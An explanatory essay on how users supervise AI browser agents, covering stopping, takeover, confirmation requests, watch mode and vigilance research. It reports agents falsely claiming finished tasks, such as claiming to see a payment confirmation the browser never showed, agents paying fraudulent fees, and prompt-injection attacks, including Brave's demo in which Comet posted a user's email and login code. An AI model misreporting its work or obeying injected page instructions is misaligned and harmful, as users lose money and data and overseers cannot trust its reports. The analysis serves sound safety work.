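According to the AI Agent Index, users could pause or stop Comet's agent at any time but had no real opportunity to take over or give feedback while it worked, even though the sidebar had a chat box. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reports that Perplexity revised the assistant to make its work clearer and to keep it within permissions the user has approved. The Index may therefore be out of date on approvals, though asking for permission is different from letting the user take over a half-finished form.

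### What happens to an action already sent

Stopping the agent doesn't undo a form it has already submitted. When the agent clicks "Register", the browser sends the child's details to the swimming school's server, which saves the registration, perhaps emails the parent, and sends back a confirmation page. Chrome can prevent the click if the parent stops the task early enough, but it can't retrieve the details after sending them.

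Chromium's code divides each action into stages. Chrome prepares and checks the action, updates its display, carries the action out, updates the display again and marks the action complete. Stopping the task during preparation can prevent Chrome from sending the form, but a moment later, while Chrome waits for the next page, the school may already have saved the registration.

If the stop interrupts the page while it is loading, the screen may still show the completed form, and the parent can easily think it wasn't submitted. Clicking "Register" again could then enter the child twice. It's safer to look for a confirmation email or check the list of courses in the school's account first.

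When the user pauses during an action, Chromium immediately gives the agent a result that means "task paused". This result includes the reason for the interruption but not whether the school received the form. If the agent treats the interruption as a failure when it resumes, it may submit the form a second time.

A comment in the July 2026 code describes a related "subtle bug". If a cancelled action takes longer than expected to end and the user resumes the task quickly, Chrome could give the agent the old action's result as the result of its next one. For example, the agent could get an error for a click that worked. The comment includes no reports of users encountering the bug.

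The parent or the agent can reverse a submitted registration only by taking a new action, such as cancelling the course on the school's website. The school may not allow this, or may charge a fee. Users can't unsend most emails, and a deleted file may not be in a recycle bin. Google's instructions make the user responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

Cloud browsers add a further delay because the instruction to stop has to travel over the internet to the computer where the agent is working. When a user presses stop on a phone, the agent may click once more before the instruction arrives.

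### Taking over a task and giving it back

In Chrome, the parent can take over the registration at any time. Gemini can also prompt the parent to take over, for example to accept the school's terms of service.

1. The parent clicks "Switch tabs" in the chat or goes to the marked tab.
2. On that tab, the parent clicks "Take over task". The agent stops acting and the page responds to the parent's clicks.
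3. The parent reads and accepts the terms and perhaps corrects the child's surname.
4. In Gemini's chat, the parent clicks "Resume" or "Give back task", and the agent continues.

The user takes over a task with a button on the task tab and hands it back with a button in the chat. Closing the tab stops the task, even if a parent who has just accepted the terms closes it thinking that Gemini is back in control. Google warns that Gemini may ask the user to take over for a step that it can normally do itself.

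In Chromium's code, a paused task must return to "reflecting" before it can act again. According to a comment in the code, the software that resumes the task is responsible for giving the agent the latest state of the browser. Without this update, the agent would choose its next click from a view of the page that predates the takeover, and might look for the "Accept" button that the parent has already pressed.

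Even a current view of the page may not show the agent why the user changed something. Suppose the parent sees during the takeover that the Tuesday course is full, chooses Thursday instead and gives the task back. The agent's instruction is still to book Tuesday, but the form is now set to Thursday. The agent may treat Thursday as a mistake and change it back, so the parent should add a message explaining the new choice.

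If the parent spends half an hour looking for the child's insurance number, the school's site may also end the session or release a place it was holding. The agent then returns to a login page, or to a form that looks complete but that the school will no longer accept.

OpenAI said that after the user returned control, ChatGPT agent would try to continue from its earlier state, but in some cases it might have to "re-establish the run" or ask the user to step in again. OpenAI did not explain what re-establishing the run involved. If it meant repeating earlier steps, the agent could have added the same item to a cart twice or started a second application.

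ChatGPT agent could also lose its place because OpenAI took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. This protected passwords, but the agent could not see what the user did and had to work out the changes from the page it found afterwards.

OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser that has replaced it are less specific. OpenAI says ChatGPT can resume a task after the user signs in through the secure form. If ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks the user to take over on a phone or computer, and a user who wants to take over earlier can ask for a link. OpenAI doesn't say whether the task continues from its earlier state after such a takeover, and it doesn't repeat the warning about re-establishing a run. The problem may remain, because a website can still change the page or end the session while the user is in control. The secure form makes some takeovers unnecessary, since the user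 can log in without operating the whole browser.

The takeover can also fail. MacStories tried the cloud browser in August 2026, the day after OpenAI introduced its secure sign-in, and reported mixed results in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. The reviewer could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login. At other times ChatGPT prompted the reviewer to take over, but the interface was frozen or the login panel did not appear.

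Signing in worked better on an iPhone. The reviewer signed in to a site with a simple username and password, and the agent then answered questions using information from the account. Apple's affiliate dashboard required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. The reviewer took over and got past it after several attempts, and the agent then collected and analysed the figures. The sign-ins carried over to the Mac, so a user whose desktop login fails may be able to sign in on the phone instead.

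One reviewer's experience a day after launch shows that a cloud task can depend on the user when the user can't reach it. A single case can't show how often takeovers fail, and OpenAI may have fixed these faults since. In auto browse, the page is open in a tab on the user's own computer, whereas the user controls a cloud browser through a remote view. If that view freezes, the half-filled form remains on OpenAI's computer. The user may have to start again in their own browser, because the two browsers have separate sessions.

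### How Journeys restores a user's own project

Journeys in Edge also helps users return to unfinished work, but the work is their own browsing. A parent who compared swimming schools last weekend might find a topic card about the schools at the bottom of the new tab page, where Edge displays up to three cards at a time.

According to Microsoft's instructions as of November 2026, Journeys bases its cards on page summaries, addresses, searches and chats, as well as the time spent on each site and the path between pages. If a parent spends ten minutes on one school's timetable and ten seconds on another's, Copilot has a clue about which one matters. In Microsoft's example of a page summary, a pizza recipe becomes a single phrase about making pizza from scratch with suggestions for toppings.

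For someone new to Edge, Copilot can make the first cards from recent history, including history imported from another browser. For these cards, it uses only page titles and addresses, not the full content of the pages. Imported history becomes part of Edge history, and other Edge features may use it too.

Journeys is off by default, and Microsoft says it filters out banking and healthcare sites, account numbers, sign-in details and sensitive topics such as medical records. It also excludes InPrivate windows and Guest Mode. These exclusions protect the user but leave gaps, so a family planning a move might get a card about neighbourhoods with nothing from the bank's mortgage pages. Non-sensitive content still goes to Microsoft's servers for summarising, although Microsoft says it does not use this data for advertising or to train AI models.

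Microsoft deletes Journeys and the data behind them after 14 days, so a parent who returns to the swimming schools after a month may have to search again. Turning Journeys off also deletes the stored data, but the user can hide a single card without turning the feature off. With history sync on, the same cards appear on the user's other signed-in PCs, but not yet on phones.

Journeys can work from short summaries because the user still decides what to do next. The parent remembers that one school was too far away, and if a Journeys card gives an old price for another, the parent will see the new one on reopening the school's page. But an agent resuming a registration needs the form itself, a login that still works and an accurate record of which steps are complete. If that record is out of date, the agent may submit the form twice.

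## The view that the agent should work alone and ask when it needs the user

A parent gains little by giving a swimming registration to an agent if they still have to watch every click. Under supervision by exception, the agent fills in the form alone and interrupts the parent only for a decision they would want to make.

The companies that sell browser agents mostly promote them as working alone and checking with the user when needed. Perplexity advertises Comet for "everything that can be delegated", from sorting an inbox to keeping track of finances, according to the AI Agent Index. In February 2026, Microsoft called Copilot Tasks "a to-do list that does itself" and promised users "control of the final decision". Google announced auto browse in January 2026 in *The new era of browsing*, where it listed chores that testers had handed over, including expense reports and driving licence renewals.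 Google also said the agent would pause at steps such as a purchase or a social media post.

Supporters of this view argue that most steps in a web task are harmless. If the agent opens the wrong school's page, it can go back. They think the user's time should go to the few steps that cost money or are hard to reverse, such as paying or sending an email. Someone who watches everything spends most of that time watching the agent scroll and use menus. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype agent that Microsoft Research built to study this kind of cooperation. One of the 12 people who tried it was uneasy about letting an agent act for them, but still said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

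### Plan approval

With plan approval, the user makes one of their main decisions before the agent starts. Google tells users to check that Gemini has understood the request, the open page and their personal information before they click "Start Task". A parent can correct a wrong birth date before any website receives it. But clicking the button also lets Gemini share the parent's information with the sites it chooses.

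Claude in Chrome has a mode called "Manually approve", formerly "Ask before acting". Anthropic's undated *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes it in two ways. According to the summary of the modes, Claude asks for approval before each action. According to the detailed instructions, Claude proposes a plan with the websites it will use and its approach, then acts independently within that plan once the user clicks "Approve plan".

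The detailed description is the one to go by. It covers the buttons the user sees, and it fits Anthropic's earlier statement that Claude carries out an approved plan without asking for permission until it is done. Claude asks again if it needs another website, wants to depart from the plan or reaches a sensitive step, such as downloading a file. On some websites, Claude does need approval for every action. Elsewhere, a user who had read only the summary would expect many more questions than Claude asks. (Claude's two other modes leave the approvals to software or skip them.)

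Correcting a plan usually takes less work than correcting the result. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, and changes the plan before the agent wastes any time. Magentic-UI writes its plans as plain sentences that users can edit. Many participants edited them, usually to add a preference.

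However, a plan gives little detail about the individual clicks. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had only two steps. A step such as "Register the child for the Tuesday course" could cover several pages of a form. Participants also wanted to change plans partway through because they had not foreseen every choice. The agent did not always adapt, and one participant complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

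### Which actions make the agent ask

Confirmation requests are meant to catch the important steps that a plan leaves open, but the companies disagree about which steps those are.

Perplexity changed Comet's rules on 6 November 2025, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update*. The article reports that Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said Comet now asked for permission to delegate a task to the assistant and to make transactions. TechRadar reports that the user's permission to click links or fill in forms lasts for the rest of the task. Logins and purchases need explicit permission, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

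The table compares Comet's rules with those of the other products. "Not described" means that the company's page or the reports on Comet do not mention the action.

| Action | Auto browse (Google, July 2026) | Claude, "Manually approve" (Anthropic, undated) | Comet (press reports, November 2025) | Copilot Tasks (Microsoft, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start work in the browser | Asks | Asks for approval of the plan | Asks once per task | Not described |
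| Pay | May ask the user to take over | Prohibited | Asks | Asks |
| Sign in | Asks before using the password manager | Asks before entering sensitive information | Asks | Not described |
| Send a message | Asks | Not described | Not described | Asks |
| Submit a form | Asks | Asks before entering sensitive information | Covered by the permission for the task | Not described |
| Create an account | May ask the user to take over | Prohibited | Not described | Not described |
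| Delete data | Asks before modifying data | Prohibited if permanent | Not described | Not described |
| Download a file | Not described | Asks | Not described | Not described |

Auto browse would therefore hand the payment for the swimming course to the parent, Claude would refuse to make it, and Comet and Copilot Tasks would ask before paying. It is less clear whether Claude would ask before emailing the school. Anthropic does not list sending a message among the actions that need separate approval, so approving a plan that includes the email may cover sending it.

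These lists do not guarantee that the agent will ask. Google says only that Gemini "aims to" ask, and warns that it might complete a purchase without permission. Copilot Tasks is meant to ask before spending money, but Microsoft does not explain whether it would ask each time it rebooked a hotel at a lower price.

The software also has to recognise an important action when it reaches one. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or place an order, so a language model checks whether each click needs approval.

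Users do not want the agent to ask before every click that might matter. Six of the 12 participants thought Magentic-UI did not need to ask before adding something to a shopping cart, but participants did want it to ask before a payment, an email or a subscription. Two preferred more questions than were strictly necessary. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind computer users, found that they also preferred to be asked before changes that are hard to undo, such as deleting content. A question beforehand may be the best chance to prevent a mistake for people who cannot easily check the screen afterwards.

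### When a question is worth the interruption

A list of actions treats a $5 swimming cap and a $500 course the same way. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a more exact rule. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read the emails a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

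LookOut chose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then

expected utility of acting = *p* × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when the user does not).

The expected utility of asking has the same form but different values. Asking is usually worth less than acting if the user wants the appointment, because the question takes time, and more if the user does not want it, because asking prevents a mistake. These values produce two thresholds for *p*. LookOut does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two and acts above the higher one.

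For a browser agent that is about to click "Register", the choice between asking and acting comes down to three quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the click is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *C* the cost of interrupting the user. Assume that the user always answers correctly and that the answer prevents the loss. Acting then costs *q* × *L* on average, while asking costs *C*. The agent should ask when

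*q* × *L* > *C*.

In an example with invented numbers, an interruption costs the parent $2 in time and annoyance, and registering for the wrong course would waste a $120 fee. If there is a 5% chance that the agent has selected the wrong course, the expected loss is $6, which is more than the $2 interruption, so the agent should ask. A mistake in sorting the list of courses would cause only a delay worth 50 cents. At the same 5% chance, the expected loss is 2.5 cents, so the agent should choose the order without asking.

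Suppose the agent is overconfident and puts the chance of a wrong course at 1% when it is really 5%. It calculates an expected loss of $1.20, which is less than the $2 cost of asking, so it registers the child without asking. Over 100 such registrations, it would make about five mistakes, costing $600, while asking every time would have cost $200.

Agents can underestimate their risk of failure. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates were most accurate when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs in the work.

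*Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model it tested on tasks with typed computer commands was overconfident. The gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. These estimates cover whole tasks, not single clicks, and typing commands differs from using web pages. But an agent that misjudges its chances this badly is unlikely to supply a good value for *q*.

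The cost of an interruption is also hard to estimate, since it depends on what the user is doing. If the parent is in a meeting, *C* might be $10. Under the rule, the agent would then register without asking, despite an expected loss of $6. Horvitz suggested delaying an action or alert until it would be less distracting. In this case, the agent would wait until the meeting is over, if the school's site holds the place that long.

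More recent work tries to estimate the value of each question. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents compared the expected benefit of a question with the effort it demands of the user. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned fixed thresholds. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits the number of questions an agent may ask and penalises a question more if its answer is unlikely to be useful. A strict limit could leave the agent unable to check with the user before paying if it has already used its last question on a minor detail, such as the colour of a towel.

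### Tests of whether agents ask at the right moments

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much occasional help improves an agent's results. They gave Magentic-UI 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires skills such as web browsing and reading files, and used a second language model as a simulated user. The agents and the simulated user all ran on GPT-4o, but the simulated user also had a human-written plan for each question.

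Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own and 51.9% with the simulated user. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each of those. When the simulated user had no written plans but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, Magentic-UI answered 42.6% correctly and asked for help in 4.3% of tasks.

Only part of this improvement can have come from well-timed questions. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plan at the start, and in 18% of tasks in the first test it supplied the final answer because Magentic-UI had not produced one. The simulated user sometimes revealed the correct answer by accident, despite the researchers' precautions.

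The simulated user also differed from real users because it was always available and never got tired of questions. Mozannar and colleagues argue that real users could help even more because they can step in at any time. But that assumes they are watching, which supervision by exception is meant to make unnecessary.

The test also could not show whether Magentic-UI asked at the best moments. The researchers instructed it to ask only after other attempts had failed. They chose this rule by trying out the system, because they had no reliable record of when an agent should interrupt.

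*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent with real people, though they were three of the paper's authors. On 27 website tasks, the agent, running on GPT-4o, succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a human helping. Humans working without the agent succeeded 89% of the time. In the joint runs, the human performed only 15.2% of the steps, about one per task.

This supports the claim that a few steps matter most, but it does not show that an agent can identify them. CowPilot displayed each proposed action for up to five seconds and the human decided when to step in, so the agent never had to recognise that it needed help.

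Wang, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, tried to predict those moments. They recorded 20 people using CowPilot for 400 tasks, then tested whether models could tell at which steps the users had intervened. A model that always predicted no intervention was right at 85.3% of steps but missed every intervention, so the researchers also scored timing on a scale from 0 to 1, with deductions for false alarms. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 and GPT-4o 0.147. Even the best model trained on the recordings scored only 0.303.

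They then built an agent that asks only when a model predicts that the user is likely to intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the original, but only four of the 16 had used both versions, so the comparison is weak. The training data also left out a group of users who never intervened. These are the people most likely to want an agent that works alone, and the recordings cannot show when they would have welcomed a question.

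Newer models still ask too rarely about information they lack. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents on requests from simulated users with different personas, who often left out requirements. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

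The models were better at following an explicit request to pause. On tasks that required action, they asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the work first, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to act. A parent who writes "show me the form before you submit it" is therefore more likely to be asked than one who relies on the agent's judgement.

*iPrefBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that operate phones. Some missing details were in the user's history, while others could come only from the user. Even the best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details in the second group.

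The opposite strategy, asking at every step, can look better in a simulation than it is. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) uses a simulated user who approves only the option that the user would have chosen and otherwise explains what is wrong with it. An agent that asks before every step can therefore succeed at every task while constantly interrupting the user. A real parent might approve the Thursday course without reading the request. Simulated answers can also be wrong. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task, and agents scored about half as well in those cases.

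### Mistakes the agent does not notice

An agent cannot ask about a mistake it has not noticed, such as misreading the Thursday course as the Tuesday one. A fixed confirmation request can partly solve this problem, because it depends on the type of action and not on whether the agent has detected a problem. Gemini should ask before it submits the form even if it has detected no mistake. The parent can then spot the wrong day and refuse, but only if the request shows the day and the parent reads it. The request also does not catch mistakes made in steps that do not trigger it, such as overlooking a cheaper school while comparing prices.

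The agent could also check its own work before it submits. *SEAM* (2026) tested this on tasks in which the agent had already seen a reason not to go ahead. The researchers recreated the agent's exact situation at the final review page, let one copy of the agent continue, and asked another whether to submit or stop. Asking reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

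The question helped most when the warning was on the review page, reducing harmful submissions by 17 to 27 points. It made almost no difference when the warning was in an email the agent had read several steps earlier. In the swimming example, the agent might notice that the review page shows the wrong day but miss that the parent's original email ruled out a particular school.

An agent that notices a problem may still not ask the user about it. *ScamWorld* (2026) placed agents on fraudulent websites. After raising a concern, they still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 cases involving payments (about 23%), but in only 3 of 360 cases involving credentials, card details or access to digital wallets. One agent decided to pay a 200-rouble "activation" fee to withdraw 100 roubles. Deceived agents that had raised a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason for continuing, and sometimes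 treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. An agent could misread a budget in an approved plan in the same way.

Supervision by exception also relies on the agent's report that it has finished, and Google warns that this report can be false. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked "Pay" and did not look at the resulting page. The agent claimed to have seen a message confirming the payment, although the browser still showed the payment form.

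*CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 and reported failure 142 times. The stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 but never reported failure, although 64 of its 331 claims of success were wrong. A user would get better work from the stronger agent but no warning about the tasks it had failed.

False reports are also common when a website behaves unexpectedly. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered what websites did during a task. Four of the six agents that worked from the text of the pages declared almost every altered run complete, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an Amazon purchase and received a forged success message. It reported the task complete without checking the order's status.

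The researchers altered the sites to make the tasks harder, so these figures do not show how often agents give false reports in everyday use. But AI companies also track the problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its safety documents for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours of GPT-5.6.

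User complaints probably understate how often agents express too much certainty. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user complaints by type and put 3.6% of them in a category for this problem. But people can complain only about mistakes they have found, and a parent who trusts an agent's false report may not discover the mistake until the child arrives at the pool.

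## The view that the user must keep watching tasks that matter

If Gemini selects Thursday by mistake while filling in the swimming form, a parent who is watching can correct the day before the school receives it, even if the agent has not detected the error. People who take this view are happy to let an agent do dull work alone, but they want the user to watch whenever a mistake would have serious consequences.

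The companies' own safety instructions tend to support this view. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" with auto browse, and says its safeguards are not meant to replace monitoring. It also holds the user responsible for what Gemini does. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, as it stood in November 2026, users likewise remain responsible for Claude's messages, purchases and changes to data. A user who is responsible for a purchase needs a chance to prevent it. Only the user knows some of the facts that a task depends on, such as when a child has piano lessons.

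OpenAI's early tests of Operator, its first browser agent, show which mistakes a watching user might catch. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical tasks, such as purchases and email management, without any of the planned safeguards. The *Operator System Card* (2025) lists 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. In the other five, the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food.

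A user looking at the screen could have spotted the wrong recipient or the wrong dish. The wrong date in the reminder would have been harder to spot, because a wrong date looks much like a right one. The bulk changes may have taken only a click or two.

Confirmation requests already deal with many such mistakes. OpenAI estimated that they reduced the risk by about 90%, although Operator requested confirmation in only 92% of the cases where it should have. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, did so before every financial transaction in the tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Watching therefore adds little at the point of payment, where the agent usually stops for confirmation anyway. It adds more during the earlier steps and when an agent continues without an answer, which ChatGPT agent could do in some cases, according to the AI Agent Index.

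### Watching one tab while using another

Google also encourages users to look away while Gemini works. In its launch post, it promised that people could "multitask without interruption", with their main work open in one tab while Gemini handled something else. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that during the launch demonstration, which included shopping for a jacket, the presenter switched tabs and talked about another feature while auto browse kept working.

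The two messages are compatible if the user watches only the tasks that matter. A programmer writing on the blog jxnl.co (2026) lets OpenAI's Codex research and draft alone, but stays present for payments, credentials, account changes and security settings. Google similarly tells users to be "extra watchful" when Gemini handles an important task, is signed in to a site with financial, legal or medical information, uses connected apps such as Google Workspace in the same chat, or does anything where a mistake could be a problem.

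That last category covers a lot of what Google promotes. SiliconANGLE lists collecting tax documents and checking whether bills are paid among the uses for auto browse, and both can involve signing in to a site with financial information. A user who followed Google's advice would watch these tasks and let Gemini work unattended on checking hotel prices and getting quotes from plumbers. This is still useful, but less than Google promised in its launch post.

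A task can also become important halfway through. An agent searching for a restaurant may open the user's calendar to find a free evening, then the mailbox to see who is coming. The user may have judged the task harmless at the start and gone to do something else. Google describes confirmation requests and user takeovers for particular steps, but no feature that makes Gemini wait when the user leaves the tab.

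### Watch mode

OpenAI went further with watch mode, which made some tasks depend on the user's presence. If Operator was working on a sensitive site, such as an email service, it paused when the user became inactive or left the page. A warning named the site and offered two choices, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". The task could continue once the user came back.

In ChatGPT agent, watch mode began when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. This was reasonable because an agent that has read someone's email can still leak it on the next website. But it meant that the order of the steps affected how long the user had to watch. A user who asked the agent to find a flight confirmation in a mailbox and then compare hotels would have had to watch the whole comparison. If the agent had compared the hotels first,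 the user could have stayed away until it opened the mailbox.

According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, Atlas applied the idea to "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions" by alerting the user that the site was sensitive and letting the agent work only while its tab was active.

Watch mode may not have worked reliably. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) described trying it on GitHub, a site for programmers, and on an online banking site the day after Atlas launched. Neither site seemed to trigger it, and the agent continued even after he switched to another application.

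The test covered only two sites, and GitHub may not have been on OpenAI's list. Switching applications may also have left the tab active inside Atlas, which OpenAI's description would allow. The lack of an alert at the bank is harder to explain, because OpenAI had named financial institutions as its example.

OpenAI has withdrawn both products. As of November 2026, its guide to the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work does not mention watch mode. The tasks it suggests include signing in to a utility account and updating records in accounting software, which seem sensitive enough to have fallen under the old rule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the launch post for ChatGPT Work, leaves users to decide when the agent should check in.

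OpenAI still advises users to watch some sensitive tasks, but they can ignore this advice, whereas watch mode was meant to stop the agent. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to letting Codex operate a computer, told users to "stay present" for settings that involve accounts, security, payments or credentials. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* advises users not to send highly sensitive data through browser tasks unless the task requires it and they are present to review each prompt.

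OpenAI may have kept a similar check without documenting it. But a cloud browser that keeps working while the user's phone is off cannot require the user to watch whenever it is signed in to a sensitive site, so the confirmation request has replaced that requirement.

### What a watching user could see of an attack

The case for watching is strongest when someone else is trying to control the agent. In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated such an attack on Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. Brave's researchers asked Comet's assistant to summarise a discussion page. Instructions on the page led the assistant to open the user's account details and mailbox, then post the user's email address and a one-time login code in a public reply.

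A watching user had a fair chance of stopping this, because summarising a page does not require opening a mailbox, and the assistant had to open several other pages before the harm was done. The user would still have had to understand what was happening and react within a few steps. Hardly anyone would have considered a summary an important task. The danger came from the accounts that Comet could reach, so a user who decided what to watch from the request alone would have missed it.

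The day after Atlas launched, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison, who reproduced the statement, added that Brave had just found browser agents from other companies leaking private data. Stuckey also mentioned a subtler attack, in which a website tries to bias the agent's opinion while it shops. Watching would do little against this attack, because the user would see the agent open ordinary product pages and recommend a product, and would have no reason to stop it.

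In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the attack tried to send a name and address from an employee profile to an outsider. It worked 50% of the time in testing. This was not a browser task, and the user probably had no page showing the details being sent.

Operator gave its user a better chance to catch the problem when an email told it to fill in a survey. OpenAI's system card shows that Operator wrongly described the email as coming from the user, but asked before opening the link. The user did not need to watch until then, but did need to read the question and realise that they had not sent the email.

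Watching therefore helps most when an attack sends the agent somewhere the task does not require. Developers' published tests include attacks of this kind. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Product and date | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had worked on older versions | 23% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Irrelevant instructions on a page | 5% |
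| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Leaking data already in the conversation | 22% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Fetching private data and leaking it | 33% |
| Claude in Chrome, November 2026 | A combination of known effective techniques | Below 0.08% |

In the July 2025 tests, the attack that succeeded most often was probably also the easiest to see, because the agent had to fetch the data first. An agent that leaks data it has already read may need only one step, which leaves the user little time to stop it.

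The rates do not form a trend because the tests differed. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's model without the product's other defences. In the Operator test, OpenAI judged only one of the remaining scenarios truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it. Anthropic tested its whole configuration with Claude Opus 4.8 and used attacks it already knew about. Google's instructions for auto browse do not give a rate.

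Anthropic's figure is still very low, at fewer than eight successes in 10,000 attacks, but if a million users each met one such attack, almost 800 could succeed. Anthropic warns that its tests may not cover new attacks. Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security because a determined attacker will keep looking for a method that gets through. For any one user, though, a successful attack would be rare, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

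### Why people miss what they are watching for

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied this problem because radar operators on long watches were missing signals. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours. Twelve times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and participants had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later one.

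Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to factories and power plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to make sure the automation works. Drawing on Mackworth's research, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The person must also be ready to take over when something goes wrong, after long periods without practice and with no clear idea of what the machine has just been doing.

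People do even worse when they have other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In a flight simulator, their 24 participants steered, managed the fuel and monitored automation that detected and fixed engine malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the automation missed.

The automation's reliability stayed constant at either 87.5% or about 56% for some participants, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about 82% of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the engine, and they detected the failures very well at either level of reliability.

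A user who answers emails while Gemini fills in a form is in much the same position as the participants who had to steer. The agent usually gets things right and the user has other work, so after enough correct forms there seems little reason to check the next one. Better defences may make this worse, since someone who has never seen an attack succeed has little practice recognising one.

Mackworth's exact figures do not apply to browser tasks. Many of these tasks last minutes, not two hours. Mackworth's jumps lasted only a moment, while a wrong date can stay on a form until the agent submits it. Users also have a personal stake in the result and can read a list of steps afterwards. But Mackworth's participants knew exactly what signal to look for, whereas a browser user has to compare each page with what they meant by the request, and may not remember every detail of it. An agent can also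 click faster than the user can read.

The half-hour limit is therefore a poor guide to how long someone can supervise a browser agent. The finding about other work matters more, because background tasks exist so that the user can do something else.

### Watching in short, marked stretches

Supporters of watching can accept all this and reply that nobody needs to watch for half an hour. In his wider research, Mackworth found that people who rested for half an hour between half-hour watches did not show the usual decline. The participants who only monitored the engine also did well. Both results support having the user watch for short periods and do nothing else, which is roughly what watch mode required.

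Suppose a swimming registration takes 12 minutes, and the agent needs the parent's email account for two of them. It could compare courses and fill in the form alone, then alert the parent just before opening the mailbox. The parent would watch for two minutes and go back to work. This takes more of the parent's time than answering one confirmation request, but it lets the parent notice if the agent opens the wrong email or starts to copy something the school did not ask for.

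However, the software has to mark the right parts of a task, and Willison's test suggests that it may miss even a bank's website. Harm can also begin on an unmarked page, as in the Comet demonstration, where the agent started on a public discussion site. An alert when the agent opened the mailbox would still have come in time, provided that watch mode covered mailboxes and the user knew why the agent should not be there. If the agent books the wrong course on the school's ordinary website, the user gets no alert.

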